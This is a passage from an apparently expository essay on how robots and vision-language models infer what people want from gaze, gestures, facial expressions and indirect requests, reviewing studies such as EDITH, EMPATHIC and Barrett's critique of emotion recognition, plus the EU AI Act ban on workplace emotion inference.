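To train the VLA, the researchers recorded one person making requests while another fulfilled them by operating the robot remotely. The instruction or the keyframe alone is often enough to determine the right movement, so a model trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on only one of them. To prevent this, the researchers blanked out the keyframe in a third of the training samples, and in another third they replaced the instruction with something vague, such as "pick up this one".

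Lee and colleagues tested EDITH on three tasks:

- A person points at three of six muffins and asks for "this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin", and the robot puts them on her plate.
- She points at two of five tumblers and at the basket where each should go.
- While assembling a stand, she looks at a particular screwdriver and asks for "that driver", and later asks for a metal part in the same way.

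Four people each ran 12 trials per task with every method, using new arrangements of the objects. EDITH completed every part of the request in 48.6% of trials and completed 75.9% of the individual parts. Two of the four people had helped collect the training data, so the robot may do less well with new users.

The systems that relied on language succeeded in under 7% of trials on average. This is a weak comparison, because nobody could tell from "this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin" which three the person wanted. A robot that picked three of the six at random would get the right three once in 20 attempts. A policy given a full description of every object is a more interesting comparison, and it succeeded only 38.9% of the time. Some objects looked almost the same, such as metal parts that differed slightly in size, and a picture of someone looking at the right one helped the robot more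 than a correct description did.

The researchers also compared EDITH with an older method that chooses the keyframe by a rule. It finds the moment when the person says "this" and checks where her gaze settles. But people tend to look at an object before they mention it, so when they ask for several things in a row, they are often already looking at the next one by the time they say "this". The older method also does worse when people are distracted. When they checked their phones between requests for muffins, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5%, while EDITH's did not fall.

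In another test with the muffins, the researchers removed the keyframe and left the VLA with only the written instruction. Success fell by 41.7 percentage points, as the VLM often described the wrong muffin, or described the right one in words that the VLA hadn't encountered in training. Success fell by the same amount when the images came from the robot's camera instead of the glasses. The VLM still found the right moment, but it was unclear from the robot's side of the table which muffin the finger was pointing at. The glasses give a clearer view because the fingertip and the muffin line up from the person's own viewpoint.

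To find out which model caused the remaining failures, the researchers had a person replace the VLM and supply perfect instructions and keyframes. Two people ran these trials. On average, interpretation caused more of the failures than movement did. Most of the VLM's mistakes were keyframes from slightly the wrong moment, especially when people made requests in quick succession. The VLA sometimes failed because the keyframe showed a view unlike any in its training, and in the tumbler task it often simply fumbled.

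Glasses like these would solve much of the problem with the nod for the woman in the kitchen. The robot would have a picture of the counter with a marker on the pan, so it would no longer have to estimate the direction of her head from across the room. But she would have to wear the glasses while she baked, and so would any guest who wanted to use the robot this way. Without them, the robot has to work out where people are looking by watching their faces.

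### Mistaking the head for the eyes

This has been difficult for VLMs. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects. In some photographs he faced the object, in others he faced a different object and moved only his eyes, and in the rest he moved naturally. The models had to choose the object he was looking at from a list. The table gives the results for the photographs in which he moved naturally.

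| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE (specialised gaze software) | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from an earlier pilot, in which 59 people judged a separate set of photographs of about the same difficulty. The researchers also tried 111 VLMs in that pilot, and 94 did no better than chance by a standard statistical test.

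The models mostly went by the direction of the man's head. When his head and eyes pointed to different objects and there were at least three on the table, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the one he was facing more often than the one he was looking at. Further tests suggested that these two models effectively ignored his eyes. Zhang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. People did well with the same small images, and sharper ones didn't help GPT-5.2. Telling the models which objects were on the table, from left to right, made little difference either. But reliance on head direction can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did worse than people when the man's head and eyes pointed to the same object.

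The researchers think the main cause is training data in which people nearly always face what they are looking at. To test this, they trained GazeLLE further on some of their own photographs. Its accuracy when the head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from about 16% to 34%. That supports their explanation, but the same people appeared in the training and test photographs, so the improvement might not carry over to strangers.

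In the kitchen, a robot with this weakness would do best if the woman turned her head towards the pan. If she kept her face towards the phone and glanced sideways at the foam, the robot would probably bring her the phone. EDITH avoids this problem because its glasses contain an eye tracker, so the VLM receives her gaze as a marker on the image.

### Mime without props

Gestures that depict an action test whether a system can recognize it without the object that would explain the movement. For *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded two actors miming actions such as shooting a basketball, playing the violin and swimming. They transferred the movements to animated characters, producing 86 mimed actions, each in ten versions with different characters, camera angles and backgrounds.

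A comparison group of sixty people identified 99.6% of the actions when they had four answers to choose from and the background was blank. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, identified 52.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Without a list of answers, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 19.8%. The models did nearly as well as people on ordinary videos of the same actions, with real barbells and basketballs, so they were familiar with the actions themselves.

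Changing the background made little difference to people but a large one to the models. When Gemini had no list of answers to choose from, its score rose to 51.2% with a suitable background, such as a basketball court behind the basketball shot, and fell to 12.8% with an unsuitable one, such as a living room. Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe each movement before answering. In 80% of its mistakes, it had described the movement wrongly, while in only 15% it had described the movement correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

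The background can serve as a useful Bayesian prior, since a person in a kitchen is probably miming something to do with cooking. But a model that relies mainly on the background will give much the same answer whatever the person does with her hands. If the woman twists her hand above her fist to ask for the jar, the model might guess that she is stirring, because people stir things in kitchens. A test that only includes mimes in suitable settings might not reveal this error.

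### Gestures in traffic

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three small vision-language models that can run inside a car without an internet connection. In eight short videos, one actor stood indoors in front of a white wall and performed gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail". The models saw eight frames at a time, covering about a quarter of a second, and chose from nine categories.

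The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers in a category that are right with the share of that category's examples it finds. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of a possible 1. Captions written by licensed drivers led to a score of 0.70, which suggests that a quarter of a second is often too short even for people.

The lowest scores came from models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53. Qwen2 would score highly on a test that contained only stop signals. When the actor pushed his palms back and forth to tell the car to reverse, models tended to describe this as a signal to stop. A car that makes this mistake stays where it is and could block a fire engine that the person was trying to let through. Even if the car recognises the gesture, it still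 has to decide whether that person is authorised to direct traffic.

This is a small pilot study with one actor and three models that were modest even in 2025, so it is less informative than the other two studies. The newest model in the three studies is GPT-5.2, from late 2025, so none of them measures what a 2026 model can do with a bare image of a face or a hand. EDITH uses a 2026 model, which chose keyframes better than a fixed rule did. But that model was given frames from the person's own viewpoint with her gaze marked on each one, which makes the task considerably easier.

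### When the same gesture means something else

Emblems depend on convention, so their meaning changes from place to place. In the United States people cross their fingers to wish someone luck, but in parts of Vietnam the same gesture can be deeply offensive, particularly to women. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) studied such differences with a dataset called MC-SIGNS, which covers 288 pairings of 25 gestures with 85 countries. They recruited 268 people to judge how offensive each gesture was in the country it was paired with. Usually five people judged each pairing, and they came from the same region of the world as the country, though not always from the country itself.

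The researchers then asked AI models about the gestures in two ways. When shown a picture and asked how offensive the gesture was in a given country, GPT-4o correctly identified 87% of the offensive combinations of gesture and country but only 42% of the harmless ones. The researchers also asked whether someone could use the gesture there for its American purpose, for example to wish a person luck in Vietnam. GPT-4o approved offensive gestures 82.8% of the time.

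The same model overestimated offence in one test and greatly underestimated it in the other. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Asking about offence suggests that there may be some, while asking about wishing someone luck suggests the American meaning. The model also flagged most of the harmless gestures, so its high score for catching offensive ones is poor evidence that it had learned the local customs.

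Yerukola and colleagues counted a combination of gesture and country as offensive if three of the five judges found it at least rude, or if even one called it hateful. Some of the model's errors may therefore involve gestures that most people in the country wouldn't mind. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study is about giving offence rather than following commands.

Cultural differences in what gestures mean still matter for robots that take commands. GIRAF's scenarios include five emblems: thumbs-up, thumbs-down, the OK sign, an open palm for "stop" and beckoning. All of these except the thumbs-down, along with pointing with the index finger, are among the gestures that the researchers collected because they cause offence somewhere. In Turkey, for example, all five judges rated the OK sign as hateful because of its homophobic meaning. A robot built on American conventions could mistake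 a Turkish guest's insult for approval and keep doing what the guest objected to.

In the Bayesian calculation, culture affects the likelihood, which is the probability that a person who wants a particular thing would make a particular gesture. If the robot has the wrong likelihood, a better camera only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. The robot can't reliably infer a person's culture from the country it is in, because a guest may have grown up somewhere else. Yerukola and colleagues also describe countries as an imperfect stand-in for cultures.

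People who live with a robot can tell it what their gestures mean. In one of Lin and colleagues' scenarios, a user made a fist while saying "come over here", and later made the fist without speaking. When GIRAF worked from a description of the hand, it responded correctly to such gestures about half the time.

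## What facial expressions show about a person's wishes

People mostly frown without intending to tell anyone anything, so a household can't agree on what a frown means the way it can with a fist or a thumbs-up. To learn from a natural sign like a frown, a robot has to infer an emotion from the movement of the face, then what the emotion is about, and then what, if anything, the person wants the robot to do.

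Suppose the robot has taken the pan off the heat and put it on the counter. The phone is still ringing. The woman looks up from her dough, frowning.

| What the frown is about | What she may feel | What she may want from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Annoyance, because the hot pan will mark the counter | To move the pan |
| The dough | Concentration, or worry that it is too wet | Nothing, or the jar of flour |
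| The phone | Irritation at the noise | To answer it, silence it or leave it alone |

The same frown is consistent with every row of the table. The robot can narrow down the first column by checking where she is looking, but her gaze won't be enough to determine the last column. For example, if she is annoyed with the robot, she may want it to move the pan, stop staring at her or get out of her light.

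Psychologists have jumped to conclusions about frowns too. In a 1983 study, researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted their scowls as anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, object that the babies may have been confused or simply upset. One of the original researchers, Joseph Campos, and his colleagues later interpreted the same facial movements as signs of general distress.

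### Do expressions mark emotions?

According to the basic-emotion view, whose best-known defender is the American psychologist Paul Ekman, emotions such as anger and fear each have a typical facial expression that people share across cultures. The typical expression of anger combines furrowed brows, wide eyes and tight lips, though individual expressions vary around this pattern. If someone smiles when angry, or scowls when she isn't, defenders usually attribute this to something other than the emotion itself, such as social rules about which feelings to show.

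Some of Ekman's evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. He told them short stories and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose from six emotions. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but did no better than chance for surprise and fear.

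These people were posing, however, and a robot has to interpret faces that people make without thinking. Barrett and her colleagues reviewed studies of both posed and spontaneous faces. They looked for *reliability*, meaning that people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, and *specificity*, meaning that people seldom make that face when they don't feel it.

Research has found that posed faces match the expected patterns much better than spontaneous ones do. For spontaneous faces, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. How often people make the face without having the emotion is largely unknown,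 because most studies don't report it.

Barrett gives a similar figure for anger in Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Angry people scowl about 25% of the time, she says, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. (In this debate a "scowl" means lowered brows, which many people would call a frown.)

Bayes' rule shows why a robot also needs to know how specific scowling is to anger. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the woman is angry, and that she would scowl 25% of the time if she were. If she would scowl 10% of the time when she wasn't angry, her scowl raises the probability of anger to about 22%. But if kneading makes her scowl 25% of the time whether or not she is angry, the probability stays at 10%. With the first set of numbers, a calm face lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%, because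 most angry people aren't scowling.

Many people take a *Duchenne smile*, in which the cheeks rise and the corners of the eyes wrinkle, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy a fighter said he was, so some of these smiles may have been closer to signals to the audience than to natural signs of happiness.

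Culture also affects how people read faces. The basic-emotion view assigns a wide-eyed, gasping face to fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Even professional actors, who have good reason to make a feeling recognisable, vary their expressions a great deal. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent expressions. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

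### The replies

Defenders of the basic-emotion view can reply that few of them ever claimed a one-to-one match between facial movements and emotions, and Barrett and her colleagues quote two who deny that one exists. If people often hide or soften their expressions, even a strong natural link will look weak in the data. That may be a good defense of the theory, but it doesn't help the robot much. If the woman politely hides her annoyance, the robot will miss it even if her face would otherwise have shown it.

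Another reply is that the link between faces and emotions may look weaker than it is if studies measure emotion poorly. Barrett and her colleagues concede that no objective measure can identify which emotion someone is having, so most studies rely on what participants report or on what researchers expect a situation to make people feel. But poor measures would equally undermine any finding of a strong link.

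Six emotions may also be too few. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can be real and still be of little help in interpreting a single frown.

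A third position, appraisal theory, breaks expressions into smaller parts. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, explain that these parts may reflect how a person appraises an event, and that observers may infer the appraisal before they name an emotion. If a frown indicated that something was getting in the woman's way, that could be more useful to a robot than the word "anger", because the robot could look for the obstacle. The same interpretation would fit both an annoyed cook and one who was concentrating.

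*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post, argues that the two camps disagree less than they think, and that each is right to reject the view it attributes to the other. In the comments on *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions*, the author separates innate behaviours, such as the Duchenne smile, from the concepts people use to sort their feelings. The smile could then be innate and universal without being a label for happiness.

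Even on the more favourable reading of the evidence, a face only makes some interpretations more or less likely, and how much depends on the situation, so a robot doesn't have to wait for psychologists to settle the debate. Barrett and her colleagues conclude that the expressions expected for each emotion aren't reliable or specific enough to justify inferring someone's emotional state from them, though they don't claim that faces are meaningless.

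### What a 95% score measures

Engineers often report much higher figures. In January 2026 the Chinese news site ECNS reported that a team in Wuhan led by Yu Li had built a robotic system that recognises emotions with 95% accuracy "in real-world scenarios". It classifies emotions as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. For 15 compound emotions, such as "happily surprised", the team claims 70% accuracy.

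These are the team's own figures, and the report doesn't explain who decided what the people in the images were feeling. Researchers usually get the correct answers for such tests by asking people to label the faces. A high score then shows that the software agrees with the labellers, who may all be wrong about what the person felt. People also agree more when they choose from a short list than when they describe a face in their own words, according to Barrett and her colleagues.

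The list of seven labels matters even more for a robot. Yu describes anger as furrowed brows, tightened eyelids and a tense mouth, and a woman struggling with stiff dough might well look like that. "Concentrating" isn't on the list, so the system would have to choose a label that doesn't quite fit, such as angry or neutral.

Suppose the system identified the right emotion 95% of the time. If the robot had a 50% chance of working out what a person was annoyed about, and a 60% chance of working out what they wanted done about it, it would get all three right about 29% of the time (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6). A perfect emotion detector would raise that to only 30%. These numbers are invented, but better recognition of emotions will do little for a robot that is mostly guessing what caused the emotion and what the person wants done.

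### EMPATHIC: learning from faces without naming emotions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained software to infer how rewarding an event was to a person directly from her face, without using emotion labels. Their experiment helped establish this approach, and much depends on how they set it up.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three rounds. After each round, the researchers added or took away $1 in chips for every point the taxi had gained or lost. At the end, participants exchanged their chips for a gift card.

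The payments gave everyone a reason to want the same thing, so the researchers knew what each event was worth to the people whose faces they filmed. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions for research, but were not told that a machine would learn from them, so the reactions were mostly implicit feedback.

The researchers programmed the taxi to drive badly. After each pickup or crash, the program chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It sometimes changed course on the way, because the researchers hoped that surprising people would make them react more.

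#### Could the researchers do it themselves?

Before training any software, six of the authors tested whether the faces contained enough information to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Each watched one shortened round from every participant, with the participant's face alongside the game, and then ranked the objects. Coloured squares hid what the objects were, so the authors could see that the taxi had reached a blue object, for example, but not whether it was a passenger or a parked car.

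The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Three objects form three pairs, and the score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. A ranking that got the best object right but swapped the other two would score 0.33.

The six authors averaged 0.209, with scores ranging from −0.176 to 0.569. Only the best scorer did significantly better than chance after correction for the number of people tested. So there was information in the faces, but most of the authors couldn't use it reliably, even though they had designed the experiment. Perhaps they would have done better with people they knew well.

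#### What the software learned

The software used an existing program, OpenFace, to measure facial muscle movements and head position in each frame. It also calculated how quickly the head was moving back and forth, to pick up nods and shakes. A neural network then took a short stretch of these measurements and estimated the probability that the person was reacting to an event worth +6, −1 or −5. The researchers didn't give the network any information about the game, so that they could use it for other tasks.

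There are six ways to assign three rewards to three kinds of object. The software started by treating all six as equally likely, then updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the taxi hit or picked up something. If the network detected a good reaction whenever the taxi reached a blue object, the assignments that gave blue the highest reward became more probable.

On rounds kept out of training, the software ranked the objects significantly better than chance. These rounds came from the same 17 people as the training rounds, so the researchers also tested the software live with ten new people. This time the taxi changed its driving as it learned from the viewer's face. It scored better than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions, though the researchers' appendix describes only eight of these scores as significantly better. In seven sessions, the software ended up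 giving the highest probability to a ranking that would lead to the best driving.

Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the live trials informally, testing unpaid friends at home. Cui and colleagues suspect the results were worse because these viewers had no money at stake. But the researchers' friends may also have been unusually willing to react.

The last test used a real robot arm that was meant to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. It earned 2 points for each can and lost 1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched it perform seven short sequences. The researchers simplified the network to judge only whether a reaction was positive, then averaged its scores over each sequence and over everyone who had watched that sequence. The resulting ranking of eight sequences had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

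That result is impressive for software that had learned only from the faces of people watching a taxi game. But it is an average over many people, so one person's odd smile would make little difference, whereas a household robot usually has only one or two faces to go by.

The design also settled two of the three questions raised by the frown in the kitchen. Participants were alone in a room with nothing else to react to, so their reactions were probably about the machine, and their pay determined what they wanted from it. The experiment shows that facial expressions can help a machine tell good events from bad ones when the cause of the reaction and the person's goal are already known, but not how a robot would find these out for itself.

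### Asking people to teach with their faces

Other researchers have told people that a machine would learn from their expressions. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) worked with TAMER, a method that lets someone train a program by rewarding or punishing what it does. People usually do this by pressing buttons, but earlier TAMER studies found that they give a lot of feedback at first and very little later. Using facial expressions might be less tiring than pressing buttons.

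The researchers had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a program to play a version of Super Mario. They told some participants that the program would learn from their happy and sad expressions as well as from the buttons they pressed. It used only the buttons, because reading faces accurately in a busy museum was too difficult at the time. Cameras recorded everyone's faces, and the researchers later trained a network to predict from the recordings whether a person had pressed the positive or the negative button.

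The predictions were more accurate for people who believed their expressions would be taken into account, and these people tended to exaggerate. Competing with other trainers made people's faces more expressive and the predictions even more accurate. In a simulation, the researchers showed that a program could learn the game from the predicted feedback alone.

The two experiments recorded different kinds of facial expression. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a visitor might smile at Mario deliberately because she thought it would teach him something. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, a student who winced when the taxi hit a parked car was probably just sorry to lose $5. Li and colleagues could also check each expression against the person's own judgment, which she had just given by pressing a button. Cui and colleagues had to assume that people's reactions matched the money they gained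 or lost.

Software trained on exaggerated facial expressions may do badly with ordinary ones, for much the same reason that posed expressions are a poor guide to spontaneous ones. Having to exaggerate expressions for a robot also takes extra effort, which implicit feedback was supposed to avoid, and it might be easier for the person to say "no".

### Late, early or about something else

Even when a reaction is clear, the robot has to work out what caused it. In the taxi experiment, reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. People reacted early because they could see a crash coming. Frowns and nods most often came about a second and a half after the event.

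In those 6.4 seconds, a household robot could lift the pan, carry it across the kitchen and put it down. If the woman frowns as the pan touches the counter, she may still be reacting to the way the robot lifted it, or she may have just noticed that it is about to knock over the flour. A robot that attributed her frown to whatever it was doing at that moment would often misjudge what she wanted.

Waiting for more evidence helps, but it also makes the robot slower. The best version of the taxi software used only facial expressions from the event onwards, so it couldn't judge an event until some time after it had happened. This delay is acceptable if the robot is learning to do better next time, but it may be too long for the robot to stop a pan from tipping over. To prevent accidents, a robot would have to react to expressions that come before them, such as a wince.

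The right length of time to examine also depends on the task. For the can-sorting, Cui and colleagues suspected that people were reacting to whole actions, such as picking up an object and dropping it in the bin, which took longer than the stretch their network examined, so they averaged its scores over the entire sequence. From the average, a robot can learn that it did something wrong in the last 20 seconds, but not what. The researchers also tried and failed to predict subtler things, such as whether each move was the best one available. A person's face may look almost identical at two neighbouring moments that differ in value.

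Reactions can also have nothing to do with how well the machine is doing. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, filmed people through their webcams as they looked at drawings made by a sketching program. Some smiled because they were amused by the idea of an AI drawing, or because they saw their own faces on the screen. One viewer beamed at a drawing that was little more than a scribble. (Whether it is wise to reward a machine for making people smile at all is a separate question.)

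Even so, the researchers improved the program with reactions from only 28 people. In their pilot study, smiles had gone with higher ratings and frowns of concentration with lower ones, so they trained the program to produce drawings that would get more smiles and fewer of these frowns. Other people later preferred the new drawings in 2,843 comparisons and the old ones in 1,770. In the taxi experiment, however, smiles were among the most common reactions but were not strongly linked to either good or bad events. A robot therefore can't assume that a smile means the same thing in one activity as in another.

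People's expectations change too. Someone whose robot has spilled the last three pans may look delighted when it gets one to the counter, but a month later she may not react to the same result. Jaques and colleagues found that as viewers saw more drawings, they looked sadder and less focused on average, whatever they were looking at.

### Newer work on reactions to robots

*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), a Yale doctoral dissertation, studies a situation closer to the kitchen, in which people are busy with a task of their own. One chapter, first published in 2023, returns to the 194 *Space Invaders* players and uses recordings of their faces. Nobody had asked the players to react in any particular way. In one game their partner came over to help early, and in the other it finished its own side of the screen first. Afterwards the players said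 which behaviour they preferred.

Candon trained several standard machine-learning models to predict the preference and scored them with F1, where 1 is perfect. Guessing in proportion to how common each answer was scored 0.33. The best result from questionnaires about the games was 0.52. Adding measurements of the face, gaze and head raised this to 0.56, and adding information about events in the game raised it to 0.60.

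People's reactions helped only a little. The questionnaires had already asked how much they liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying it was, and these two answers were the most useful information in the version Candon examined. The study doesn't show how well software could do with faces alone. Faces may be more useful than the results suggest, because the software used summaries of each game, such as averages, and ignored the order of reactions. Candon also had to leave out 166 of the 360 people recruited, for reasons that included poor internet connections and too little usable video of their faces.

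Another chapter presents recordings of people playing games with a humanoid robot and posing for a robot photographer. The analysis suggests that people may react less to a robot over time. If so, software trained on people's first half-hour with a robot could wrongly classify people who have grown used to it as indifferent. Candon's most recent system combines button presses with a different kind of implicit feedback, the physical actions people take while working alongside the robot.

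Teams in the ERR@HRI challenges, a series of research competitions, work on the narrower problem of detecting from people's reactions that an interaction with a robot has gone wrong. The 2024 challenge used data on the faces, voices and posture of people talking to a robotic coach. The 2025 challenge used conversations with robots that ran on large language models and sometimes misunderstood people, interrupted them or failed to answer.

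In 2025 the organisers labelled the robot's errors separately from moments when the person seemed to want to correct it. Either can happen without the other. The woman in the kitchen may not care that the robot put the pan on the wrong mat, or she may want to correct it when it has done exactly as she asked because she has changed her mind. A robot that recognised when she wanted to correct it could stop and check, but it would still have to find out what she wanted instead.

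### Reading faces at work

In the European Union, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This restricts robots that read workers' emotions from their faces in factories, where they might be useful because a worker with both hands full can't easily press a button. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers selling systems for this purpose as well as using them. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

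The Act's preamble justifies this partly on the scientific grounds that systems for inferring emotions have limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues identified the same three shortcomings in the research on facial expressions. The preamble also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. A worker can hardly refuse to let her employer's robot watch her face, and her employer might use what it records to judge her.

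A factory robot may still use a camera to detect that a worker is frowning, nodding or raising a hand. The preamble says that detecting an obvious expression or gesture doesn't count as recognising emotions unless the system infers an emotion from it. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions. So a robot may stop when a worker raises her palm, or slow down when she seems exhausted. Unless there is a medical or safety reason, it may not infer from her frown that she is annoyed with it and change its behaviour to please her.

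Software like EMPATHIC is harder to classify because it estimates a reward directly from facial expressions, without naming an emotion. The preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, and a score for how pleased a worker is with a robot looks very much like a measure of satisfaction. A manufacturer would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the argument that such software infers only how well the robot is doing.

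The system for schools that the Wuhan team helped build would face the same problem. According to ECNS, dozens of schools in China use it as a kind of psychological counsellor that listens to pupils' complaints and adjusts its answers to their facial expressions. A European school could use a similar system only if the system fell under the medical or safety exception.

The ban doesn't cover what the woman's robot infers about her in her own kitchen. But if she employs a carer or a cleaner, her home is also a workplace, and using a robot that watches every face in the room may be illegal.

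## What an instruction leaves unsaid

Words usually show what someone wants better than a frown does, because people choose their words to be understood. But people leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, and even a request for water leaves a lot unsaid.

When a woman at her kitchen table tells a robot "I'm thirsty," she describes how she feels but leaves out the *request*. If she says "Bring me some water" instead, she makes a request but leaves out a *detail* (which of the nine cups and glasses in the cupboard to use) and a *limit* (the robot shouldn't spill water on the floor). She also leaves out the *purpose*. She may want to drink the water, add it to dough that is too dry, or cool a burnt finger.

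A robot asked to fetch water can often work out the unstated details if it knows what the water is for. It should bring a clean glass of water for a drink, a measuring jug of lukewarm water for dough, and a bowl of cold water for a burn. For the burn, it should move as fast as it can, even if it spills a few drops on the floor.

When a person leaves a limit out of an instruction, she usually still expects the robot to respect it and would complain if it didn't. She may also have a particular detail in mind that she didn't mention. For example, if she always drinks from the blue cup, she may expect the robot to know that. Or she may not care which cup she gets.

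People leave much out of their instructions because they expect others to know the world as they do. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, give the example of someone who has to fetch an object from a room where a baby is asleep. Most people would move quietly without being told. Someone asked for milk will look in the refrigerator, or for a kitchen if there is no refrigerator nearby. A robot has to get this knowledge from its designers or its training.

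Asking people to list their expectations doesn't fully solve the problem. As people become experts, they do more of a task automatically and describe less of it, so Leahy and Siu recommend that engineers interview them and also watch them at work. They also suggest drawing up a table of common human expectations against the parts of the robot, to see where the two might clash. They haven't yet tested whether this leads to better robots.

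### How a question can be a request

Grice was the first philosopher to analyse how a hearer can recognise a request phrased as a question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He started from the cooperative principle, which is that people normally say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific maxims follow from it, such as being relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs but no more. With these maxims, according to the course handout *Grice's System*, a hearer can reason that if someone's words seem beside the point, but there is no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, she probably means more than she has said.

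John Searle applied this idea to requests in *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975). He noted that the hearer must be able to do what the speaker asks, and that a sincere speaker must want it done. People can make a request indirectly by bringing up one of these conditions. "Could you get that?" is about the robot's ability, and "I'd like you to get that" states the speaker's wish. "Are you made of aluminium?" doesn't work as a request because it brings up neither condition.

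Searle's own example was "Can you pass the salt?" In the kitchen, his reasoning would go roughly as follows:

1. She has asked whether I am able to get something.
2. She is cooperating, so her question must have some point.
3. She almost certainly knows that I can, and nothing suggests that she is curious about my abilities.
4. She therefore probably means more than the question.
5. Being able to do something is a condition for being asked to do it, and she has just brought up that condition.
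6. A pan is about to boil over and her hands are covered in dough, so she probably wants someone to get it.
7. Since there is no better explanation, she is asking me to get it.

Searle didn't think people consciously go through these steps. "Could you" is such a customary way of asking that hearers rarely consider the literal question. But the steps show which facts the inference depends on. If a customer in a robot shop asks "Could you lift a pan?", the third step fails because she may well want to know whether the robot can. The right response is then "Yes".

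Some philosophers say that such a sentence is only a question that functions as a request, but the robot has to deal with the pan either way.

"I'm thirsty" is harder to interpret. It mentions neither the robot's ability nor anything the speaker wants it to do, and she may only be explaining why she is about to stop kneading. A direct request avoids this problem. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives the example of "Open the window", said by someone who wants fresh air in a room where the window is closed. It can only be a request, although the speaker still hasn't said how wide to open the window.

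The maxim about information helps with such details. If the woman doesn't say which cup she wants, she presumably thinks that the robot can tell or that any cup will do. If the robot can find no reason to prefer one, it becomes more likely that she thinks any cup will do, and the robot can take the nearest clean one. This inference can be wrong if she has overestimated what the robot knows.

### An idiom taken literally

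Searle's hearer looks for a further meaning because the literal one seems pointless. This method can fail when the hearer could carry out the literal meaning. In Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an angry physicist on a space base swears at a robot and tells it to go lose itself. The robot hides among 62 others that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, has to find it quickly because the company has secretly weakened the law that makes its robots protect people.

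A person would know that the physicist only meant "go away". A robot that didn't know the idiom might still have doubted the literal meaning, because a sincere speaker wants what he asks for, and the physicist had no reason to want an expensive robot to disappear in the middle of his work. Taking the order literally also makes it hard to cancel, because Calvin's team can't give the robot an order to come forward that is strong enough to override the first one.

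### Six possible targets

A robot that looks beyond the literal content of an instruction has to determine how far to go. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) lists six things a machine might be aligned with. They often coincide, but it isn't hard to construct a case in which all six differ.

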